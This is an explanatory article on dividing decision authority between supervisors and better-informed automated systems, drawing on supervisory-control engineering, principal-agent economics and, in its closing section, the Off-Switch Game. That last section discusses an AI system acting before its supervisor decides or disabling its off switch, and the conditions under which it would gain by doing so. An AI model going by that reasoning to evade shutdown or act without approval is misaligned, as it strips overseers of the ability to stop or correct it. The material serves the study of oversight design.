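# Allocating decision authority between a supervisor and an automated system that knows more

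## The problem and its terms

Many automated systems work under a person or an organisation that has the right to give them orders but has less information about the situation than they do. For example, a remote pumping station has a controller that acts on readings from dozens of gauges. Its supervisor, in a distant office, sees only two of those gauges and can send an order to open or close a valve. Suppose the supervisor sees the pressure fall and orders the valve open, but the other gauges show water escaping from a cracked pipe just beyond it. Opening the valve would make the leak worse. Should the controller carry out the order?

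The answer depends on three things that are easily confused: who has which information, who prevails when the supervisor and the station disagree, and how the supervisor learns what the station did after receiving an order. Each can change without changing the others. The water company could send every reading to the office, which would give the supervisor more information but the same authority. It could program the station to refuse any order that feeds a leaking pipe, which would move part of the decision to the station, but the supervisor's screen would still show two gauges. Or it could install a flow meter beyond the valve and connect it directly to the office, so that the supervisor could tell whether the valve had moved, but not whether moving it was wise.

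### Authority, veto and deference

The *supervisor* is the person or body that gives instructions to a system and answers for the result. The *subordinate system* is the machine, remote station or AI agent that receives the instructions and acts on the world. An *information asymmetry* exists when one side has information relevant to the decision that the other lacks. Each side can have such information at the same time. For example, the station has the vibration readings, while the supervisor may know that a repair crew is in the valve chamber, which the station's gauges don't show.

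*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model on these terms in 1997. If the station recommends a valve setting every hour and the supervisor, who has two gauges to judge by, approves every one, the supervisor keeps the formal authority, but the real authority has moved to the station without any change in the rules.

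The *final say* is the right to prevail when supervisor and system disagree. A *veto* is the narrower right to block a proposed action, without the right to choose another. A supervisor who has only a veto can keep the valve shut but cannot make the station slow its pumps instead. *Deference* means leaving a decision to the other side when one could act oneself. It may be sensible, for instance when the station has a long record of good settings and a bad one would do little harm. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. Deference and automation bias look the same in the station's log, where both appear as a proposal followed by an approval. Telling them apart takes an experiment, or at least a record of the cases in which the system was wrong.

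Authority can also pass from person to machine, or back, while the system is running. This is called *trading of authority*. For example, the station might take control of the valve when the line to the office fails and return it when the line recovers.

A *readback* is the receiver's repetition of an instruction, so that the sender can correct errors. It shows only that the order arrived intact, not that it took effect. If the station then reports "valve open", the report may mean only that the controller sent current to the valve motor. An *independent indication* measures the result without relying on the command signal or the system's own report. The separately wired flow meter would provide one.

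### Supervisory control

Engineering work on this relationship began with machines that were too far away to steer by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on them from the early 1960s. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how a transmission delay affected the time people needed for a simple handling task. They found that in some circumstances they could predict that time from performance measures that did not depend on the delay. Four years later, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered manipulators that would work on the moon on command from earth. The operator would face a delay and would also be unable to observe the surroundings directly. They proposed a remote unit under computer control that could make limited decisions of its own, supervised from a home base. The information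 asymmetry was therefore one of the original reasons for letting the machine make decisions.

Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) traced the name to an analogy with human staff. A supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and condense the detailed results into a summary. A computer can do both jobs. The supervisor then has the same problem with a computer as with staff, because the summary comes from the party whose work the supervisor is supposed to oversee.

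In the strict sense of supervisory control, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop, meaning that it measures the effects of its own actions through sensors and corrects them. A looser sense includes computers that turn a command into detailed actions, or raw data into a display, without immediate feedback. For example, a pumping station under strict supervisory control would move its valve until a flow meter showed the requested flow. Under the looser kind, it might run the valve motor for twenty seconds and stop. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell the two apart, because in both cases the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer.

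They divided the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. They did not expect the supervisor to know everything. A complex system that acts partly by itself produces more events than one person can follow, and even a person with access to all the relevant facts may be unable to take them in and weigh them. Giving the supervisor every reading is therefore only a partial solution. The workshop's ideal was a system that supplies only what a decision needs, in an understandable form, draws attention to failures and suggests courses of action. This is sensible advice, but each item in it gives the subordinate system some influence over what the supervisor sees, and therefore a share of real authority.

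According to the workshop, operators act on how trustworthy the system seems to them, whatever its actual merits. An operator who distrusts the lower level spends time checking it and beyond some point prefers to do the job by hand. Operators can also trust the system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators would hand a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

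A simple example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. The operator has information the lift lacks, and the override has no downside. Those conditions are harder to meet in larger systems. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes six stages of development. The first four run from an operator working directly on the task, through displays and controls, to computers that assist and then act by themselves for short periods. In the fifth, one computer sits with the person and another at the distant task, linked by a communication channel. In the sixth, one person supervises several such tasks. Each stage puts more between the person and the work, and in the last the supervisor must also divide attention among tasks.

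### The levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and became known for its scale of ten levels of automation. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table below condenses the levels as Cummings (2014) reproduces them in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* and adds a column showing who has the final say at the moment of action.

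| Level | What the computer does | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Person |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Person |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Person, until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Computer |
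| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts, and ignores the person | Computer |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because a supervisor who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the supervisor hears afterwards. A supervisor who hears in time might still undo a reversible action, but the scale does not cover this.

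The levels also leave out most of what matters in the pumping station. They rank who decides, and they cover information only where they distinguish between kinds of report or menus of options. They don't cover the evidence behind a recommendation. Suppose two stations are at level 5, so the automated system in each needs a supervisor's approval before it moves a valve. If one supervisor sees all the gauges and the other sees only two, they have the same formal authority, but the second can do little except agree or refuse blindly.

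A later refinement partly addresses this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and lets each have its own level of automation. The pumping station may then have a low level for deciding, since the supervisor chooses, and a high level for acquiring information, since the station reads the gauges and selects the two readings that go to the office. This lets a designer see that the supervisor's decision depends on information the station selected. The scheme still does not record what information the supervisor and the station each have when they disagree.

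Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, objected instead that the ten levels describe the authority relationship but very little of what each party does. He proposed specifying each task and resource that a supervisor delegates, and the authority that goes with it. His categories of authority are plainer than the numbered levels. Under *full* authority, the subordinate acts and need not report. Under *inform*, it acts and reports. Under *override*, it acts unless the supervisor intervenes, and under *approval*, it waits for consent. Under *recommend*, it proposes a course of action, and the supervisor decides which one to follow and who will carry it out. One mission can combine several categories. In Miller's example of a reconnaissance flight, the automation might need approval to get an aircraft airborne, have full authority over the route, and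 only recommend how to photograph the target. He conceded that the scheme does not guarantee that a supervisor with the right to override can do so in time.

None of these scales specifies which level a designer should choose. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reports that critics faulted the 1978 scale for this, but states that the scale was never meant as design guidance. Cummings defends it as a vocabulary engineers can use to compare designs.

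### Fitts's list

The earliest systematic proposal for dividing the work is older than any of this. In 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote a research plan for American air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the day. People, they concluded, were better at

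- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment.

Machines were better at

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- repeating routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, which included computation
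- doing many things at once.

The group rightly warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that sensors and computers now outdo people in several of the categories where the list rated humans better. Attempts to agree on a replacement for the list have not succeeded.

The main objection to such a list would apply even if it were up to date. The list encourages designers to treat a job as a set of separate parts and to replace a person with a machine wherever the machine scores higher. Cummings reports the criticism that this gives engineers a possibly mistaken justification for replacing people. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the swap can go wrong because automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination. For example, an operator walking round a pumping station to read the pressure gauge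 would have heard a failing bearing on the way. If the company automates the gauge reading, it also loses that chance to detect the fault. The idea of a straight swap still persists. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person formerly carried out.

Even a correct comparison of abilities would not settle who should have the final say, because whichever is better at the task may lack the relevant facts on a given day. In Cummings's example of route planning, an algorithm finds the quickest path far faster than a person can, but it may have no information about an accident or bad weather on the way.

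Fitts and colleagues also wrote in the 1951 report that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and decisions should be made near the source of the information. Pilots should make the immediate flying decisions because they have direct access to altitude, icing and remaining fuel. Controllers have the weather and traffic over a wide area, so they should plan and coordinate the flow. Fitts and colleagues meant the principle to apply to dividing work between people and machines as well as among people. It works well when most of the information for a decision is in one place. If the gauges are at the station and only the office knows about the repair crew, the principle doesn't settle who should decide until one side has told the other what it knows.

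Fitts and colleagues were also sceptical of having a machine run the process while a person watches for trouble. People who watch for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without understanding the current and recent traffic. So a right to intervene is of little use without continuous information. They concluded that machines should in general monitor people, with equipment that would, for example, make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. That amounts to a mechanical veto over the human decision. The chairman of the committee that sponsored the report expected disagreement on this and noted in his foreword that research could settle it.

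### Kinds of evidence

Sheridan and Hennessy weighed three settings for such research. Laboratory tasks permit control but may miss conditions that matter in practice, simulators let researchers force failures on operators but are expensive and require considerable training, and real systems have real stakes but little experimental control. All the evidence on who has the final say involves similar trade-offs. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about each side's information and aims, but not whether those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can show that a change in information or authority caused a change in decisions, at least for the people and task studied. Field data show what supervisors do with deployed systems, but often not why. Accident investigations can trace one instruction to its result in great detail. At Überlingen in 2002, for instance, two aircraft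 collided after one crew followed the air traffic controller and the other followed its resolution advisory (an instruction to pilots from an airborne collision avoidance system to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate). But because an investigation starts from a failure, it cannot show how often the same arrangement works. The engineering of command verification shows which faults a particular check would catch. Rules and proposals show who is supposed to prevail, though in practice a different party sometimes does.

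## Economic models of delegating to a better-informed subordinate

The scales of automation list the possible divisions of authority but not how a designer should choose among them. Economists have studied that choice for decades, mostly for managers and their staff. They call the supervisor the principal and the subordinate the agent. In many of their models, a supervisor with little information does better by leaving some decisions to a subordinate who has more, even if his aims differ somewhat from hers. One reason is that people put less work into gathering information if they may be overruled. Another is that they slant what they report to a supervisor whose aims they don't share, though neither reason necessarily applies to machines.

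### Authority and the effort to find out

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole consider a supervisor and a subordinate who can carry out at most one of several projects. At the start, all the projects look alike to both of them. The supervisor's best project brings her a profit *B*. The subordinate's best project, which may be the same one, brings him a private benefit *b*, such as easier work or a better career. Some projects are so bad that both people would rather do nothing, which brings each of them zero, than pick a project at random.

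Two numbers between 0 and 1, *α* and *β*, describe how well the supervisor's and subordinate's aims agree. The supervisor earns *αB* on average if the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead, and the subordinate earns *βb* on average if the supervisor's favourite does. In the simplest version, *α* and *β* both equal the probability that the two people favour the same project.

Each of them can work to discover what the projects are worth. The supervisor succeeds with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that rises more and more steeply, and the subordinate succeeds with probability *e*, at a similar cost to himself. If the supervisor keeps formal authority, her expected payoff is

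*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*.

The first term covers the cases where the supervisor finds out and picks her own favourite. The second covers the cases where only the subordinate finds out, so he proposes his favourite and she approves it.

The supervisor approves the subordinate's proposal, even though she knows he chose the project to suit himself, because her alternatives are worse. The proposal is worth *αB* to her on average, while doing nothing is worth zero and picking a different project blindly would probably lose money. The subordinate therefore has the real authority.

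This result assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never hurts the supervisor. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would lose her money, and he can prove what each project is worth, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. The supervisor of a pumping station could likewise approve no valve setting until she has flow readings that exclude a leak. If she could verify the readings, this rule would let her avoid the worst setting, though she still couldn't pick the best one.

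If she delegates formal authority, her payoff becomes

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g(E)*.

Under delegation, the subordinate's preferred project goes ahead whenever he has found it, and the supervisor's knowledge affects the choice only when he has none. If neither changes their effort, delegation lowers her expected payoff by *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*. The loss includes the factor *Ee* because formal authority matters only when both of them know what the projects are worth.

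In return, he takes more initiative. While she keeps authority, his work is wasted whenever she also becomes informed, so the marginal return on his effort is (1 − *E*)*b*. Under delegation it is (1 − *βE*)*b*. With *E* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.5, delegation raises the return from 0.70*b* to 0.85*b*, so he works harder.

Whether delegating benefits her depends heavily on *α*. Ignoring her effort cost, if *B* = 1, *E* = 0.3, *e* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.9, she gets 0.678 by keeping authority and 0.660 by delegating. The gap would close if delegating raised *e* to 0.63. If *α* is 0.5 instead, she gets 0.51 by keeping authority and only 0.50 by delegating, even if he then always finds out.

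Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of tax evasion or embezzlement, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrongdoing and more checking produces better behaviour. In their model, nobody knows the right action until somebody looks for it, and a supervisor who looks harder discourages the subordinate from looking.

Delegation may not lead a machine to gather more information. A pumping station's gauges, for example, read the pressure just as often whether or not the office can overrule the controller. If *e* is fixed, delegation brings no gain in initiative but still carries the loss of *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*, so on this model the supervisor should keep formal authority. Delegation could still affect the initiative of the people who build and maintain the station, since they may spend less on sensors whose readings rarely change a decision. But that would be a reason to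 consider the maintenance contract, and a fairly weak reason to give the controller the final say.

### Overload, urgency and the cost of intervening

A supervisor can lose real authority without giving up any formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she oversees several subordinates, and the more total attention she gives them, the harder it is to give more. With each additional subordinate, she learns less about each one's projects and approves more proposals she would have rejected had she known more.

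In their model, a firm should nevertheless take on more subordinates than its supervisor can comfortably handle. An overloaded supervisor can't interfere much, and her subordinates work harder because they know it. A promise not to interfere wouldn't have the same effect, because she would break it whenever she had time to look. This benefit also depends on the subordinates' initiative. A person who supervises forty automated pumping stations loses control without getting extra effort in return.

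Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the supervisor can investigate a subordinate's proposal before approving it, but each minute of delay loses some of the benefit. She weighs the value of acting now against the chance of finding something better in the time left. In the simplest case, with no discounting and a constant chance of discovery per minute, she should approve at once if *α*/(1 − *α*) is at least that chance multiplied by the number of minutes for which the decision matters. If she has a 10 per cent chance per minute of finding the better option and *α* is 0.8, she should approve without checking any decision that matters for 40 minutes or less. If *α* is 0.5, the limit falls to 10 minutes. A deadline can therefore lead her to approve proposals without checking them, and the closer the subordinate's aims are to hers, the longer the deadline at which this happens.

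Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate starts work without asking and the supervisor can stop him later at a cost. She intervenes only when the benefit to her exceeds that cost. This resembles what Miller called override authority, and its mix of initiative and control lies between approval and full delegation. Much depends on whether the action is reversible, since the cost of stopping the station is irrelevant once water has flooded the valve chamber.

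The allocation of authority also affects what the subordinate tells the supervisor before either starts to investigate. Suppose he has early information that would make her search easier. If she can overrule him, he gains from sharing it only if *β* exceeds *e*, meaning that he would do better under an informed supervisor than by relying on his own search. If their aims differ too much, he keeps quiet. If he has formal authority, her knowledge can only help him, because she can suggest an option when he has found nothing but cannot overrule him.

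Real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often supervisors overrule their subordinates can be misleading because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, a subordinate who expects to be overruled may not make the proposal at all. A low count may mean that the supervisor has given up control, or that she has so much of it that nobody bothers to challenge her.

### Strategic advice

If the subordinate already has the information, the supervisor could ask him for it and then decide, but the subordinate may adjust his answer to get the result he prefers. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to choose an action that depends on it. When the two have different aims, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*,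 corrected incorrect statements in the proof, and the theorem stands.

A standard example uses a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, the number is the flow of water that a district needs, which only the pumping station can measure. The supervisor's loss is the square of the difference between the actual flow and the need. The controller's target exceeds the need by a fixed bias *d*, perhaps because its designers worried more than the company does about low pressure. We also assume that the controller sends whichever report will bring the flow closest to its target.

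With a bias of 0.1, the supervisor can't rely on exact reports. If she took them at face value, the controller would report 0.6 when the need was 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, it would report 0.7, and no other correction would make exact reports reliable. A coarse report can be reliable. If the controller can report only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3, the supervisor supplies the middle of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At a need of exactly 0.3, the controller's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both flows. Below that boundary "low" brings the flow closer to its target, and above it "high" does, so the controller gains nothing from a false report. The supervisor's expected loss is about 0.031.

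If she delegates, the flow is always 0.1 too high and her loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If she decides with no information, she supplies 0.5 every time and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. At this bias, her loss from delegating is therefore about a third of her loss with the best advice she can get, and about an eighth of her loss with no information.

For a bias of *d*, the supervisor's expected loss is *d*² under delegation and 1/(12*N*²) + *d*²(*N*² − 1)/3 under advice with *N* intervals. The largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*d* is less than 1. The table gives the results for five biases.

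| Bias | Loss under delegation | Most intervals the advice can have | Loss with the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.27 | 0.0729 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the supervisor should prefer delegation to advice as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better up to a bias of 1/√12, or about 0.29. Advice becomes more informative as the two parties' aims get closer, but the loss from delegation falls faster than the loss from relying on advice. At a bias of 0.01, the supervisor loses 33 times as much with the best advice as with delegation.

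Whether the supervisor should delegate depends as much on her own uncertainty as on the controller's bias. Suppose she already knows that the need lies within a range of width 0.2. She loses only 0.0033 by guessing the middle of that range, compared with 0.010 by delegating to a controller with a bias of 0.1. At that bias, delegation beats guessing only if the range is wider than about 0.35. A few more gauges in the office could therefore make guessing the better choice, even though the controller would still have more information than she does.

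Delegation here also requires the supervisor not to interfere afterwards, which is difficult. When the controller sets the flow at 0.6, the supervisor can work out that the need is 0.5 and will want to correct the setting. If the controller's choices allow for that correction, delegation loses its advantage. In a single encounter, a supervisor would overrule a subordinate whenever she knew better, but Aghion and Tirole suggest that one who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters.

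The case for delegation also depends on the assumption that the controller's reports are strategic. An ordinary flow meter does not distort its readings. If the station sent its true reading, the supervisor could keep authority and lose nothing. But a slow line or a busy supervisor may limit even an accurate station to a short summary. If the summary shows only which of two equal intervals contains the reading, her loss is 0.021, more than if she delegated to a controller with a bias of 0.1. With three intervals her loss is 0.009, slightly less than with delegation. For a simple machine, the useful comparison is therefore between its bias and the coarseness of its reports. The full strategic model fits systems that select their messages for their effect on the supervisor.

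### Vetoes and limits

A supervisor can compromise by delegating the decision but keeping a veto. Dessein found that the veto typically makes her worse off, even though she need not use it, unless the conflict of aims is extreme.

The pumping station shows how a veto can do harm. Suppose a veto leaves the flow at a default of 0.5, and the controller, which has a bias of 0.1, proposes what it would have chosen under delegation. The supervisor can then infer the need from each proposal, and she vetoes whenever the need is closer to the default than to the proposal, which happens for needs between 0.4 and 0.6. When the need is 0.58, the controller's target is 0.68, but a veto would set the flow to 0.5. A proposal just above 0.7 would avoid a veto, so the controller does better by proposing that. But if it did the same for every need between 0.5 and 0.6, that proposal would indicate an average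 need of about 0.55, and the supervisor would veto it too. The controller would then have to propose an even higher flow. Because the controller now chooses its proposals to avoid a veto, the supervisor learns less from them about the need.

A veto is sometimes the better choice, though. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) report in *Accept or Reject?* that Marino (2007) showed a veto can beat delegation even when the bias is small, because it discourages the subordinate from proposing certain poor projects. They also report Mylovanov's (2008) finding that a supervisor can use a veto to reach the best available outcome if she chooses the default carefully. Aghion and Tirole recommend a veto where the subordinate has a tempting option that would harm the supervisor and that she can recognise only afterwards. How well a veto works therefore depends heavily on what happens after it and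 on whether the supervisor will recognise a bad proposal.

If the company sets a limit of 0.9 on the flow in advance and lets the controller choose any flow up to that level, the expected loss at a bias of 0.1 falls from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. The limit applies only when the need is high, where the controller would overshoot the top of the range. The limit doesn't depend on the controller's reports, so the controller can't avoid it by changing them.

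Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested such limits in a laboratory. A worker knew which of four situations had arisen, and a manager did not. In three situations both preferred the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could keep the decision and listen to the worker, or delegate it, with or without excluding some projects. In theory, the best form of delegation depended on the probability of shared interests. Above 0.70, it was a free choice. Between about 0.52 and 0.70, it was to exclude the project the worker preferred in the conflict situation, and below that, to allow only one project.

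Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as their interests diverged from the workers', but the degree of divergence had no significant consistent effect on whether managers delegated at all. They often kept authority and relied on the workers' advice. This worked better than the main theoretical predictions suggested, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a modest number of trusting managers made honesty worthwhile for the workers. Because the workers were people, whether an automated system would behave the same way needs to be tested.

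### Decisions with only two options

The advantage Dessein found for delegation depends on the supervisor having a range of actions to choose from, but many supervisors of automated systems can only approve or refuse. Garfagnini and colleagues studied this kind of binary choice and found that, with an uninformed supervisor, advice and delegation lead to the same result whenever the advice has any influence on her.

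In Garfagnini and colleagues' model, a project is either good or bad, and the subordinate sees an imperfect signal between 0 and 1. A higher signal means the project is more likely to be good. If good and bad projects are equally common, and the supervisor gains 1 from a good project and loses 2 from a bad one, she would refuse every project without advice. If she saw the signal herself, she would accept projects with values above 0.67, given the simple signal distribution used in the model. A subordinate who gains an extra 1 from every good project recommends acceptance above 0.5. This threshold is lower than she would choose, but three in four of the projects he recommends are good, so she gains an average of 0.25 from each one she accepts. She therefore accepts exactly the projects he would have accepted if he had had the authority.

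If the subordinate's extra gain exceeded 3, he would recommend so many bad projects that the supervisor would do better to refuse everything. Delegation would then hurt her, so when the only options are to accept or refuse, asking for advice is never worse than delegating and is sometimes better. With only two options, the subordinate has less room to distort his advice because he cannot steer her towards an intermediate action.

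The supervisor does better still if she has a signal of her own. Advice then works better for her than deciding the clear cases and delegating the doubtful ones, and better than requiring both of them to agree. When the subordinate knows that the supervisor must also approve, he can be less careful with his own vote. Adding a human approval step may therefore lower the subordinate's standards.

Many systems involve several linked decisions, so the supervisor can keep some and delegate others. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, models two such decisions. Giving the subordinate control of one improves his advice about the other if the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, and worsens it if they are substitutes. Pump speed and valve opening could well be complements, since a wider valve is of little use with slow pumps.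 If so, the company might get better reports about the valve by letting the station set the pump speed. In Alonso's model, sharing control is worthwhile only when the subordinate tends to overstate what is needed.

### Dividing authority between a person and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a company that has both an employee and an AI system. The company decides which of the two has the final say. The AI finds the company's best project with probability *E*, without effort, and otherwise finds nothing. The employee has to work to find anything, and his aims differ from the company's because he has a favourite project of his own.

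Suppose *B* and *b* both equal 1, *α* is 0.8, and the employee's effort costs him *e*²/2. Without an AI, he gets the full benefit of whatever he finds, so he works until the marginal cost of effort, *e*, equals 1. He therefore always finds his favourite, and the company earns 0.80.

Now the company installs an AI with *E* = 0.5 and gives it authority. The employee's findings matter only in the half of cases where the AI finds nothing, so he cuts his effort to 0.5. The company earns 1 when the AI finds something. When it doesn't, the employee finds something half the time, and the company earns 0.8. On average, the company earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. This is less than it earned before, even though the AI costs nothing and is never wrong when it finds something.

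Leaving the final say with the employee doesn't fully solve the problem. If he finds nothing, he can still take the AI's suggestion, which is worth *β* to him, so his effort falls to 1 − 0.5*β* and the company earns 0.80 − 0.15*β*. With *β* = 0.5, the company earns 0.725, which is more than under AI authority but less than with no AI. In this example, human authority beats AI authority if *β* is below two-thirds, and an AI with authority beats having no AI only if *E* exceeds 0.75.

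These numbers are favourable to the employee, because he finds out everything when he works alone. With *b* = 0.6 he would succeed 60 per cent of the time without the AI, and the company would earn 0.48. With the AI in authority his effort would fall to 0.3, but the company would earn 0.62. In this model, therefore, an imperfect AI does harm mainly where it displaces someone who was already doing the job well. Athey and colleagues offer no data on how far people's attention really drops, which experiments would have to measure.

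They go on to name four types of AI that a company might want:

- *Replacement AI* has the final say, and the company wants it as capable as possible. This suits a system that is close to perfect.
- *Augmentation AI* leaves the final say with the employee, and the company again wants it as capable as possible. It suits a weaker system and a well-aligned employee whose effort hardly changes as the AI improves.
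- *Unreliable AI* has the final say, but the company deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be, so that the employee goes on working.
- *Antagonistic AI* leaves the final say with the employee and makes suggestions that he particularly dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid needing them.

The last two follow from the assumptions, but they are hard to take seriously as designs. The model leaves out other ways a company could get more effort from its employee, such as paying for it or measuring it. The more useful lesson is that an AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how well the AI and its human colleague will do together.

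### Systems that select the options

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea of real authority to AI systems that prepare decisions for people. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the supervisor has some chance of discovering the other projects herself, but a manager who sees only three options has to know that a fourth exists before she can ask for it.

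Park adds a difficulty that the older models don't have, which he calls stacked delegation. A company that buys an AI system delegates judgement to it, but the vendor has already limited what the system will recommend. An employer can change a manager's incentives or monitor him more closely, whereas the buyer of a commercial model can only change the prompts and the way staff use it. Park compared versions of an open model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when the context justified a change.

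Park shows mathematically why a strong initial leaning is hard to shift. On a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, a system that picks one of two options 90 per cent of the time has to move about 0.5 to become evenly balanced, while a system that picks it 99 per cent of the time has to move about 1.6. His experiments show that recommendations can be rigid, but they don't measure how often managers give way to them, because he tested models rather than managers.

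Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, make the same point about research teams that include AI. They regard human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality. The paper offers a design framework and no new measurements, but its conditions match the economic models well, because each one either makes the supervisor more likely to learn the facts herself or lets her demand proof before she agrees.

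### Unknown biases and scattered information

Dessein's model assumes that the supervisor knows the subordinate's bias. This assumption matters more than any other when the subordinate is a new AI system. If the supervisor doesn't know the bias, a small chance that the system is badly misdirected can outweigh a good record in ordinary cases. In the pumping example, suppose nine controllers in ten have a bias of 0.1 and the tenth has a bias of 0.9, and the supervisor can't tell which she has. The average bias is 0.18, below the limit of 0.29. But the loss from delegating is the square of the bias, which averages 0.090. Guessing would give her a smaller average loss, 0.083.

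Results are mixed when the supervisor does not know the subordinate's bias. Garfagnini and colleagues report a result by Ottaviani in which such a supervisor does better by taking advice than by delegating. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that either can be better if the bias depends on what the subordinate privately knows. In the off-switch games, it is the machine that is unsure what its supervisor wants.

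In the standard models, one party also holds all the relevant information, and that information is reduced to a single number. At the pumping station, the controller has the gauge readings, but the office knows about the repair crew. When the supervisor has information of her own, or the subordinate sees only part of the situation, the case for delegation weakens and sometimes disappears. Both sides in these models also know all the possibilities, so the models don't cover a supervisor who has never thought of a cracked pipe.

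Finally, these models assume that the chosen action is always carried out. A supervisor who keeps authority and decides on a flow of 0.5 gets a flow of 0.5. In a real station, she would depend on the controller to open the valve and often also to report whether it had opened.

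## Game models of an AI system that can act, wait or switch off

In the economic models, the subordinate must accept the division of authority the supervisor chooses. An AI system might instead act before she decides, or disable the means of stopping it. Researchers in AI safety have used simple games to work out when such a system would do better to wait for her. Most of these games remove the conflict of aims by giving both sides the same payoff, so the only remaining difficulty is that the two sides know different things.

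### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take some action and a supervisor who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the supervisor, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If the action goes ahead, both receive its value to her, and otherwise both receive zero. She knows that value and the robot doesn't, because it depends on her preferences. The supervisor therefore has the better information, unlike at the pumping station.

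Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a supervisor who always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the off switch alone, even without a separate rule about off switches.

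Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option here. With a rational supervisor, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it puts the chance of +10 at 99 per cent, waiting gains it only 0.1.

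The result also requires her choice to depend on the action's value, and the robot to treat her pressing the switch as evidence that the action was bad. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

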